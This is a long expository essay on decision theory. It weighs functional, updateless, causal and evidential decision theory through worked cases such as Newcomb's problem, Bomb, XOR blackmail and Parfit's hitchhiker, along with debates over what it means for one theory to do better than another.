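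The hotel comparison is incomplete, because the two hotels cost almost the same when the traveller switches. In the standard Newcomb problem, if the prediction depends either fully on the agent's function or not at all, the advantage of taking one box jumps from $979,000 to −$1,000. An agent who weights the possible graphs by her credence in them avoids this jump, because the advantage falls smoothly as she becomes less confident that the prediction depends on her function. But MacAskill denies that there is a fact about whether it does, so he could reply that she has nothing to assign a credence to.

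Dependence might also come in degrees. Demski discusses a predictor who bases her prediction on the agent being Scottish. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is part of why the agent takes both boxes. If the agent supposes that she takes one box, he suggests, she might also suppose that those 10% do too. That could be too small a change to affect the prediction, in which case the agent should take both. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

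### Rival definitions

Some forum writers have tried to improve the definition. Casper accepts MacAskill's point that a predictor can do well without knowing the function an agent computes, for instance by watching her play other games. He proposes that a predictor depends on an agent to the extent that it uses correlations a designer could not break by choosing different source code for the agent. A prediction from eye colour fails this test because a designer could make a blue-eyed agent take either option without affecting the prediction, while a prediction from past behaviour passes because different code would have produced a different record.

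One commenter objected that the original definition already covers this case, since the agent's earlier choices came from the same decision procedure. This is right if the procedure has not changed, but the connection may not be the one that FDT needs, because a prediction can depend on the agent's function without matching what she does now. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent has taken one box in more than half of her previous games. An agent who knows this rule can take one box slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise, and average nearly $1,000,500.

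Other commenters objected to centering the theory on a choice of source code. One objection was that people do not choose their source code, though Casper replied that they can adopt new habits of thought. A second was that if an agent's choice of code results from its earlier code, the explanation never ends. Another commenter said that an agent following this kind of theory keeps a fixed algorithm and chooses only its outputs.

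Casper regards FDT as what CDT recommends to someone choosing an agent's code before the game. This gives his definition of dependence an exact causal meaning but excludes a case that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to include. If two species independently arrive at the same decision theory, redesigning a member of one would not affect the other, so they are not dependent under Casper's definition. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, reads the original definition more loosely, as covering any two decision processes that involve the same calculation, even if one person does the calculation and tells the other the answer. This reading fits a predictor who merely models the agent, but deciding whether a process "involves" a calculation is no easier than deciding whether it "computes" one.

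### From programs back to brains

Proofs can avoid the question of whether two systems run the same algorithm only when there are programs to prove things about. The formal Prisoner's Dilemma specifies the programming language and which output counts as cooperation, and Slepnev's `world()` specifies which output puts $1,000,000 in the box. Newcomb's predictor isn't given a program that the agent's brain is running. Someone has to say which program it is, and the debate about whether rocks and walls implement programs is about what makes such a claim true.

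Whether an agent takes one box or two partly determines which function her brain counts as computing. It does not determine what her brain would compute on inputs it has never received, or which of its outputs are mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two calculators must agree insofar as neither makes an error. But if a calculator displays 7335 for 6288 + 1048, it may be an adding machine that malfunctioned, or it may have correctly computed a function that differs from addition only in this case. An engineer could decide between these by checking what the calculator was designed to compute, but nobody designed the brain.

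MacAskill thinks FDT's best response would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. Demski thinks one of the main obstacles is that such accounts tend to make unrelated things, like the US economy, depend on the agent's choice, which he says a successful account should not do. He also says he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks whether an organism suffers depends on which computation it is running. This gives him a reason to expect an answer to exist, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that view of the mind.

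Defenders of FDT don't need a single correct interpretation if they can show that every reasonable one leads to the same choice, as happens with the simulation that prints 1. To refute them, a critic would need two descriptions of the same predictor that both fit what she would do in other circumstances but lead FDT to recommend different choices. A predictor who is right 99% of the time may be such a case. She could be described as running the agent's function and malfunctioning 1% of the time, or as correctly running a function of her own that usually gives the same answer. FDT has no settled rule for how the output of that second function varies with the agent's.

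## Whether philosophers' decision problems are fully specified

Agent-foundations researchers also accuse philosophers of leaving out three things. First, EDT and CDT start from probabilities, and CDT also needs a causal graph, but neither formula specifies how an agent with beliefs about her own choice could arrive at consistent probabilities. Second, an agent who can prove what she will do gives every other act a probability of zero, so EDT cannot compare her act with the alternatives. Third, the stories philosophers use to test theories often omit how the agent came to be in the situation.

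### Beliefs about one's own choice

A follower of EDT can end up doing anything if her beliefs about herself are extreme enough. If she is certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she takes both, because EDT drops the other option. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if she is certain that she will take one box, she takes one. Her belief is accurate either way, and EDT's formula gives no reason to start with one belief rather than the other. Wolfgang Spohn had noticed the problem in 1977.

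Philosophers have proposed rules for what an agent should believe about herself. Jeffrey suggested that she choose only an act she would still prefer once she was sure she would choose it. Eells argued that an agent who knows her own motives will not treat her act as further evidence about what caused them. Yudkowsky and Soares regard both proposals as ways of pushing her credence in one-boxing to zero in Newcomb's problem, so that she takes both boxes. Two philosophers can therefore accept the formula of evidential decision theory and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because they give the agent different beliefs about herself.

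Some decision problems give the agent beliefs that could not be true if the people around her made decisions the way she does. In the smoking lesion problem, she believes that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no such correlation. She must therefore live among people who decide differently, and she must not know this or whether she herself likes smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

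A philosopher can reply that a decision theory evaluates acts given the agent's credences, which may be stipulated in an example. Logic likewise determines whether a conclusion follows from premises but doesn't supply them. Real people also have false beliefs about themselves, and a theory should still specify what they ought to do. This reply is a good defense of decision theory as a standard for judging acts, but it doesn't help a programmer, who has to write the code that produces the credences.

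Skyrms and Joyce came closer to what a programmer needs by modelling deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly revises her credences about which act she will choose. In one example, Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. A rule of the kind Skyrms studied raises her credence in any act whose expected utility is above her current average, then rescales her credences so that they add up to 1.

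Suppose she starts out 60% confident that she will stay. She then thinks Death is 60% likely to be in Damascus, so by CDT staying is worth 400 and fleeing 599. The average, weighted by her confidence in each act, is 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 599 = 479.6, and fleeing exceeds it by 119.4. If every 1,000 units of excess add 1 to an act's weight, the weight of fleeing rises from 0.4 to 0.5194. After rescaling, her credence that she will stay is 0.6/1.1194, or 53.6%. The next two rounds bring it to 51.6% and 50.8%, and it approaches the 50.05% at which the two acts are equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a follower of CDT without such a procedure could go on changing her mind until Death arrived, give up after a fixed number of rounds, or believe that she was staying in Damascus while she rode to Aleppo.

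At 50.05% she is indifferent, so something else has to determine her choice. Frank Arntzenius suggested in 2008 that she use a source of apparent randomness that she can't predict. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Death can predict it. In their version, her life is worth $1,000,000 and she can buy a truly random coin for $1, which would give her a 50% chance of escaping. She refuses, because CDT already values her own predictable choice as if it gave her that chance. This objection is to CDT's answer rather than its precision, since the deliberating agent's beliefs and behaviour are now well defined.

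The causal graph is harder to supply. Demski argued that CDT needs impossible suppositions too, because physics is ultimately mathematics. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* answered that any system with known laws of motion has well-defined causal counterfactuals, found by changing its state at one moment and applying the laws from there. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. But someone still has to specify which change in a computer's transistors or a person's neurons counts as taking one box. CDT's advocates can leave that to common sense in a story about a person, but a specification for a machine has to include it.

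### Acts the agent has ruled out

Certainty causes the same trouble in a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. A follower of EDT who is certain she will take the $1 cannot consider the $100, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she takes the $1.

Joyce avoided this problem by treating conditional probability as basic, which Karl Popper's axioms allow. Alan Hájek has argued that we need such a notion anyway. If someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero. But given that it does, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. An agent with such probabilities can be certain that she will take the $1 and still believe that she would have $100 if she took the other bill.

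This reply works when the agent's certainty comes from experience or habit, but not when she has proved what she will do. Under Popper's axioms, every proposition has probability 1 conditional on a contradiction. Suppose that an agent's program returns ONE in Newcomb's problem and that she holds the truths of arithmetic fixed whatever she supposes. Then "my program returns TWO" contradicts them, so conditional on it, "the box is full" and "the box is empty" both have probability 1. She could let some truths of arithmetic be false under that supposition, but then she would have to decide which others to give up. FDT's critics ask its defenders to explain how to make the same choice. Demski says that EDT's advocates must either deal with such cases or show that they can't arise, even for an agent that is a computer program.

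A more practical reply is that nobody is ever completely certain what she will do, if only because a cosmic ray might strike her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares designed the Cosmic Ray problem to test this reply. The agent again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If that happens, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then if she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has probably struck her, and she can expect to lose $900 overall. EDT therefore tells her to take the $1, so her belief about herself turns out to be right.

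Popper's axioms make no difference here, because neither act has probability zero. But the agent takes the $1 only if she is already nearly certain that she will. If the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, her credence that she would take the $100 without one must be below about nine in a million. An agent who begins her deliberation undecided, as Skyrms's and Joyce's agents do, takes the $100. The problem is therefore most serious for an agent who knows enough about her own program to predict her choice before she has finished making it.

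### Bomb

MacAskill's case against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* rests largely on an example he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which she can see, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. She errs only once in 10²⁴ cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted the agent would take the right box and so put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice will not affect how anyone treats her later.

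EDT and CDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should take the act that brings the most utility.

Comparing two policies before the predictor runs the simulation shows why FDT's defenders disagree. The comparison assumes that the simulated agent sees the bomb and the note, and that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing L dollars.

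- If she would take Left even on seeing a bomb, the predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she pays nothing. Once in 10²⁴ cases the predictor errs and she burns. The average cost is L/10²⁴.
- If she would take Right on seeing a bomb, the predictor nearly always puts one there, and she pays $100.

The two policies tie when L is $10²⁶, roughly a trillion years of the world's current economic output. Someone who values her life at $10 million loses only 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average by being disposed to take Left. If her loss from burning exceeds $10²⁶, FDT also recommends Right. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar threshold in a case where a blackmailer demands $1,000 not to release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000. FDT refuses to pay if the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers less than 0.1% of the time, and pays if the rate is higher.

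A commenter suspected that people misjudge Bomb because they reason poorly about tiny chances of horrible outcomes. He imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning whoever presses it to death. He thought most people would not touch it, although anyone who drives a mile accepts a far larger risk. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the predictor's error rate. With a 5% error rate, a disposition to take Left costs $50 on average, and a disposition to take Right when there is a fine costs $95. FDT then recommends paying a $1,000 fine that the agent could avoid for $100. This still seems odd, so the horror of burning is not the only source of the intuition against FDT.

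### What the simulation sees

Everything so far assumes that the simulated agent sees a bomb, but MacAskill doesn't specify this. As another commenter on his essay pointed out, she might see an empty left box. Any sensible agent would take the empty box because it's free, so the predictor expects Left regardless of what the agent would do if she saw a bomb. A bomb then appears only when the predictor errs, so the agent loses nothing by being disposed to take Right if she sees one.

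| What the simulated agent sees in Left | Average cost of taking Left even if it holds a bomb | Average cost of taking Right if Left holds a bomb | FDT's advice on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | L/10²⁴ | about $100 | Left, if L is below $10²⁶ |
| No bomb | L/10²⁴ | $100/10²⁴ | Right, if L is above $100 |

In the second row, FDT agrees with EDT and CDT, and Bomb is no objection to it.

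Philosophers can easily include the missing detail. For example, in Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing that both boxes are full. That rule is enough to calculate each policy's value. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. An agent who would take only box B when it is full gets $990,010 on average, while one who would take both gets $11,000.

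Even with the detail filled in, the advice in the first row depends on what the agent cares about. If the simulation is detailed enough to be conscious, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about what happens to herself, whichever she is. She may reason that if she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her, but if she is the real person, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. The commenter observed that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, with nothing to mark which person in a history is "me". He thought this might be a defect in a theory for human beings but not in one for AI systems, which nobody needs to make selfish in this way. Another commenter replied that before she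 opened her eyes, even the selfish agent would have wanted to bind herself to take Left.

### How an agent gets into the story

Because of cases like Bomb, Demski wants every decision problem to include a way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. For Bomb, the construction would include the simulation, what it sees, the rule for placing the bomb, and the error rate. Together these determine how often each kind of agent sees a bomb. MacAskill's story begins after the agent has seen the bomb, but it also gives an error rate, which Demski takes as an admission that the other outcomes are part of the problem. If the predictor were perfect, an agent who takes Left could never see a bomb, so the story would describe something impossible.

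Demski also says that Savage's theory would endorse FDT's advice if the model included the predictor. Whether it would depends on how one lists the states. If the states are "the predictor is right about me" and "the predictor is wrong about me", being disposed to take Left is the better act whenever L is below $10²⁶. If they are "there is a bomb" and "there is no bomb", and the agent's credence in each is the same whatever she chooses, taking Right on seeing a bomb is better whenever L is above $100. Newcomb's problem has the same ambiguity. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing pays more in both. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $999,000 more in the first and two-boxing pays $1,001,000 more in the second, so neither act dominates. Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) draws lessons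 from Newcomb's problem about the limits of decision theory.

Savage knew that someone has to choose the states. He distinguished the "grand world", which includes everything that could matter to a person, from the "small worlds" people use to make particular decisions. Each state of a small world lumps together many states of the grand one. He thought it would be ridiculous to ask anyone to plan her whole life before deciding anything, so he accepted small worlds as unavoidable. But he admitted that a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still give different probabilities from the grand world, and that he had no practical test for when this happens, though he thought the danger was remote. The disagreement about Bomb is over whether a small world can harmlessly leave out the predictor's simulation, and Savage's theory does not settle it.

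### Philosophers who made the complaint themselves

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) mentions a friendly being from another planet and its record of correct predictions, then acknowledges that he has left out details by remarking that "one might tell a longer story". He only needed the reader to be almost certain that the prediction would be right. Later authors have varied the wording, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* notes before giving its own shorter version.

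Some philosophers thought that this was not enough. In *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, Levi (1978) held that Newcomb's problem is underdescribed. One gap is in the predictor's record. She can be right 99% of the time overall, and even 99% of the time for each kind of prediction, without being right about 99% of one-boxers. Suppose that 10,000 people have played and that 99% of her predictions of each kind were correct. She predicted one-boxing for 100 players, of whom 99 took one box. She predicted two-boxing for 9,900, of whom 99 also took one box. Only half of the 198 one-boxers then found $1,000,000, so the value of one-boxing, based on this record, is $500,000 and not $990,000. One-boxing is still the better choice by EDT, but a reader who knows only that the predictor is "99% reliable" cannot work out its value.

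Maitzen and Wilson (2003) go further and call the problem ill-formed. They argue that it leads to a regress, because the agent's circumstances include a prediction of the choice she makes in those circumstances. Slepnev's `world()` program suggests that the circularity is harmless. It runs an agent that has its own code and that of `world()`, but the calculation still ends because the agent searches for proofs up to a fixed length instead of running the programs.

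Writing the problem formally removes this worry but does not make the formulation neutral. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) factors the joint probability of the prediction g and the choice y as either P(g | y) × P(y) or P(y | g) × P(g). If the problem fixes P(g | y), the agent's choice changes the probability that the box is full, and she should take one box. If it fixes P(g), her choice can't change that probability, and she should take both. The paper concludes that the story can be stated either way but not both ways at once. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) contains a short program for the case, with prizes of $1 and $10, that gives the two predictions equal prior probability and finds that one-boxing is better. The paper also reports general agreement that a formalization which ignores the correlation between choice and prediction gets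 the wrong answer. Causal decision theorists would dispute this, because they think the correlation should not affect the choice.

Nozick's story is complete enough for the two theories philosophers usually compare. EDT needs the probability that the box is full given each act, and CDT needs only the credence that it is full. Neither uses information about how the predictor made her prediction. FDT does, so a philosopher who uses a story as evidence against FDT should include that information. In Bomb, this means saying what the simulation saw. Demski also wants to judge agents by how well they do across the whole construction, including the cases in which no bomb appears. A causal decision theorist could describe the construction in full and still deny that it matters to someone who is looking at the bomb.

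## What would show that one decision theory does better than another

Demski's proposal to judge agents by how well they do across a whole construction requires a measure of performance. Philosophers more often support a decision theory with axioms on preference, principles such as Guaranteed Payoffs, or its verdicts on particular cases. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory mainly by appeal to the utility agents get from following it.

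### The argument from utility

Their clearest example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT would see nothing to gain by paying once in the city, and they know this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay. If the driver judges honest and dishonest promises equally well, someone who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and someone who would not pay loses $990,000. FDT recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents should hide the correct theory from their children.

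Causal decision theorists usually answer such comparisons by appealing to dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that applying dominance requires deciding what to hold fixed while the act changes. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better if we hold the prediction fixed, and one-boxing is better if we hold fixed the match between prediction and act. If we compare acts by conditional expected utility, abstaining comes out ahead in the smoking lesion problem. Each theory therefore has its own version of dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares propose comparing theories by utility instead, but that also requires deciding what to hold fixed.

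### What "more utility" could mean

MacAskill finds several different measures in the FDT paper:

- the utility that followers of a theory get
- the average an agent would get by facing the same dilemma repeatedly
- utility "in expectation", without saying at what point the agent expects it
- the utility that theories tend to achieve in practice
- success within a class of "fair" problems
- utility in possible worlds other than the one the agent is in

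He thinks "does better" most commonly means that a theory would produce more utility over the lifetime of an agent who followed it, and he objects that this depends on the world. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If he knew that she did not have the gene, he would hope that she follows CDT. If followers of FDT were burned at the stake, he would hope that she follows any other theory.

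The measures can rank theories differently even on a single problem. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and everyone who finds box B empty takes both boxes.

| Average winnings | Agents who take only B when it is full | Agents who take both when B is full |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who find B full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Among those who find B empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
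| Among all of them | $990,010 | $11,000 |

The first row favours CDT and the second favours neither. The last favours FDT, because 99% of the first kind of agent find the box full and only 1% of the second kind do. The first two rows hold fixed what the agent sees, as CDT does when it evaluates an act, while the last lets it vary with her disposition, as FDT does. In the discussion under *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz prefers to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, but admits that he cannot prove the test is more adequate.

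Comparing people in the same visible situation does not always favour CDT. In XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it is infested and she will not. Suppose 5% of houses are infested.

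| Average loss | Agents who pay on receiving the letter | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Among all of them | $50,950 | $50,000 |

EDT recommends paying because payers who receive the letter have sound houses. CDT and FDT recommend refusing because paying does nothing about termites. Comparing recipients would give CDT's answer only if the payers and refusers had houses in the same condition. But no payer with an infested house receives the letter, so that comparison can't be made.

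In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Preston Greene (2018) accepts that people who maximize evidential expected utility tend to end up far richer in Newcomb's problem. He denies that this vindicates EDT, because their success does not generalize to other problems, such as XOR blackmail. Anyone who judges decision theories by their success still has to say which problems count, and in what proportions.

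### "Fair" problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best in every problem. Their example is a rule to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. So they limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

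They also describe a problem that their definition does not handle. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet an FDT agent is always punished, while a CDT agent may not be. They think it would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does. But they know of no principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another. They write that they do not know whether FDT is optimal, "or even (on a formal level) what optimality consists in".

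In his referee report, Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of a fair problem. If it means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. MacAskill similarly thinks it is a weak argument for FDT that it does best in a class of problems its defenders cannot define.

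This objection is strongest in a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes are the same as in the original problem, but the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original, and leaves it empty otherwise. Everyone takes both boxes here, so people who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count a nearly identical case as unfair because it punishes agents for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference between this case and the original, since both demons reward a disposition.

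Newcomb's problem and the Revenge differ, but not in a way that will persuade a causal decision theorist. A follower of FDT thinks that the agent can get the million in Newcomb's problem by choosing differently in that problem itself, but that she cannot do this in the Revenge. A causal decision theorist thinks that she cannot do it in either.

Schwarz describes another case, Procreation, in which a person knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT. FDT does better on average only if the average also includes people who were never born, at whatever low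 utility the agent assigns to not existing. FDT's defenders cannot easily call the case unfair on the ground that the outcome depends on the father's choice, because the outcome of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on the twin's choice.

How well a theory does also depends on what its followers want. In Schwarz's Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose one of them follows CDT but cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve 2 years in total if she does too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve 10 either way. So she stays silent. Schwarz says that to succeed in a world like ours he would build a CDT agent who cares about others, though he allows that purely selfish agents might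 do better with FDT.

### The price of refusing blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what an agent gains by following FDT in a problem they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay when they receive the blackmail letter, while those who follow FDT refuse.

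Suppose the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly that a refuser will pay. Someone who would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If the chance of a mistake is 0.09%, a refuser loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which FDT recommends paying. But a refuser would lose only $110 on average at that rate, so 0.011% looks like a slip for 0.11%, which would make the average loss $1,100.

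Refusers' $100 advantage at 0.09% holds only on average over everyone. A refuser who receives the letter loses $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for a payer who receives it. The advantage also depends on the blackmailer recognizing every payer. If she were cautious and recognized only half of them, payers would lose $500 on average and refusers would still lose $900, so FDT would recommend paying.

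### Optimal by its own prior

Demski admits that the FDT paper could have defined fairness exactly in a simple setting, and he supplies one. He takes "gets the most utility" to mean having the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior, in what game theorists call a single-player game in extensive form. This is a tree of moves, some by the agent and some by chance, with a utility at the end of each path. The tree also records which points the agent can't tell apart, and a policy must specify the same move at all of them. Mechanical blackmail can be written this way:

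1. The blackmailer simulates the agent receiving the letter, and the simulated agent pays or refuses.
2. If the simulated agent pays, the blackmailer starts the program. If she refuses, the blackmailer starts it by mistake with probability 0.0009.
3. If the program starts, the real agent receives the letter and pays or refuses.

The agent has the same information in steps 1 and 3, so she must respond to the letter the same way in both. Paying has an expected utility of −1,000 and refusing −900, so UDT recommends refusing.

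The proof that UDT is optimal in any such tree is short. Each policy f gives a probability to every ending, so it has an expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ P(ending | f) × U(ending), summed over all the endings.

UDT picks the policy f* with the highest expected utility, EU. If the agent followed some other theory through the same tree, her moves would form some policy g. Since g is one of the policies UDT compared, EU(g) is no greater than EU(f*).

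This is true almost by definition, because the test of success is what UDT maximizes. The setting does make the question of fairness easier, because the endings depend only on moves and chance, so an agent can't be penalized for the theory behind her moves. A tree can also include Newcomb's Revenge. Suppose the agent may face either the original problem or the Revenge, and the demon is 99% accurate in both. One-boxers in the original problem gain $979,000 from their disposition if they face that problem and lose $980,000 if they face the Revenge. UDT then recommends one-boxing in the original if the probability of facing it is above about 50.03%, so the dispute becomes about which problem is more likely rather than which is unfair.

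The proof does not show which decision tree describes the agent's situation. A causal decision theorist could represent the blackmailer's prediction as a chance move that leads to a letter with some probability q, whatever the agent's policy. Paying would then cost q × $1,000 on average and refusing q × $1,000,000, so UDT would recommend paying. UDT is optimal both in this tree and in the one where the prediction depends on the agent's policy.

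Demski says his setting does not cover games with several players. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a game, in which ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote and each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If all ten follow FDT and know that they all do, they vote and gain $999,000 each. If one of the others never votes, anyone who votes loses $1,000. So each person's best policy depends on what the others choose.

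Demski's setting also leaves out uncertainty about mathematics. He says such uncertainty makes it unclear what expected utility by the prior means. For example, suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging uses the parity of a remote digit of π instead of a coin. An agent whose prior gives odd and even equal probability should adopt the policy of paying. But if her prior already includes the correct digit, and that digit leads the predictor to ask for money, she should refuse. We can't say which policy is optimal without deciding how much arithmetic the agent had done when she formed her prior.

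### Why the prior should be the test

MacAskill objects to Demski's test with a choice of sandwiches. His prior was that he preferred avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and learned that he prefers hummus. He thinks an agent who maximized expected utility by the prior would choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. If the prior gives a 60% chance of preferring avocado, and the preferred sandwich is worth 10 and the other 4, then always choosing avocado is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and choosing the one he prefers is worth 10. So the example is not a problem for UDT.

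The harder cases are those in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy, because the policy that is best by her prior may then require an act that she now knows to be worse. In Bomb, an agent may see the bomb and regret being disposed to take the box that holds it. Demski compares her to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds and complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike the gambler, who has already placed the bet, she can still take the other box. Greene says in his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the time of decision. Demski instead privileges the prior, and his theorem gives philosophers no reason to do the same.

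The theorem also does not compare what agents actually win. Someone whose prior makes her nearly certain she will face Newcomb's Revenge can follow UDT perfectly, take both boxes in the original problem and leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by requiring accurate beliefs, but then the test depends on the world as well as on the theory.

Demski also appeals to the requirement that a theory endorse its own use. He grants that CDT and EDT are optimal by their own definitions, but says that in many of the paper's cases their followers would choose FDT for later problems, while followers of FDT would keep it. This is a real asymmetry, but a theory can endorse itself without being good. For example, a rule to choose the alphabetically first option would endorse itself if its name came first among the theories.

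### Commitments and opponents

Two forum posts from July 2026 try to explain FDT's verdicts without claiming that it is a better theory of rational choice. One recasts it as a theory of commitment. Its writer asks readers to resolve now that they will always do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this resolution pays the driver on reaching the city. The writer accepts that paying is irrational at that point and describes the subject as the study of how to make one's future self act irrationally when that helps.

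Causal decision theorists can accept much of this. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the prediction. In his view, she would later be carrying out a plan, not making a decision. But he doubts that people should bind themselves to one-boxing without knowing which problems they will face, because they might face the Revenge instead. The forum writer considers the general resolution good by definition. Yet a person who might face either problem can't tell what it would be good to have committed to without estimating how likely each is. The proposal avoids the claim that burning to death in Bomb is rational, but it still needs a prior and an account of what depends on the commitment.

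The other post, by a writer who has published academic work in decision theory, argues that decision theory starts to become game theory whenever predictors act on what the agent would do in circumstances that may not arise. The writer uses this to explain why followers of FDT can look irrational in the rare cases where things go wrong. In mechanical blackmail, for example, an agent who would refuse to pay has a 0.09% chance of losing $1,000,000, but blackmailers nearly always leave her alone because she would refuse.

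Game theorists have long studied threats and promises that people would not want to carry out later. Many game theorists require a player's strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, and under this requirement an agent holding the letter would pay. Demski describes UDT as the result of dropping the requirement. Treating predictors as opponents explains why refusing can be worthwhile, but it weakens the claim that FDT outperforms its rivals in general. How well a policy does in a game depends on who else is playing, and an opponent can be designed to exploit almost any policy, as in the case of the programs that read each other's code.

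## Theories built to meet both standards

Savage's ideal person never has to calculate, and the proof that UDT is optimal covers only an agent who plays alone and knows all of mathematics. Since 2015, several writers have tried to combine exact conditions on rational choice with an agent that could run on a computer, or that is part of the world it acts in. Others have kept the kind of theorem philosophers prove and tried to make its agent less idealized.

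### Asking less of the ideal agent

Gaifman and Liu removed two of the least realistic assumptions in Savage's system. Savage's proof requires the union of every infinite sequence of events to be an event. If a coin is tossed forever, the agent must therefore have preferences about bets on whether it lands heads infinitely often. Gaifman and Liu prove a representation theorem without this requirement, so the agent could consider only events that some finite number of tosses would settle. Savage also assumes that every consequence has a constant act, which produces it in every state, so his cook must imagine wasting a good egg even when the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu assume only that there are at least two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally, which is enough to give utilities to acts with finitely many consequences.

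This is a clear gain by the philosophers' standard, because the same kind of conclusion follows from weaker premises. It does little for a programmer, because the agent still ranks infinitely many acts and the theorem does not describe how the agent could work out the ranking.

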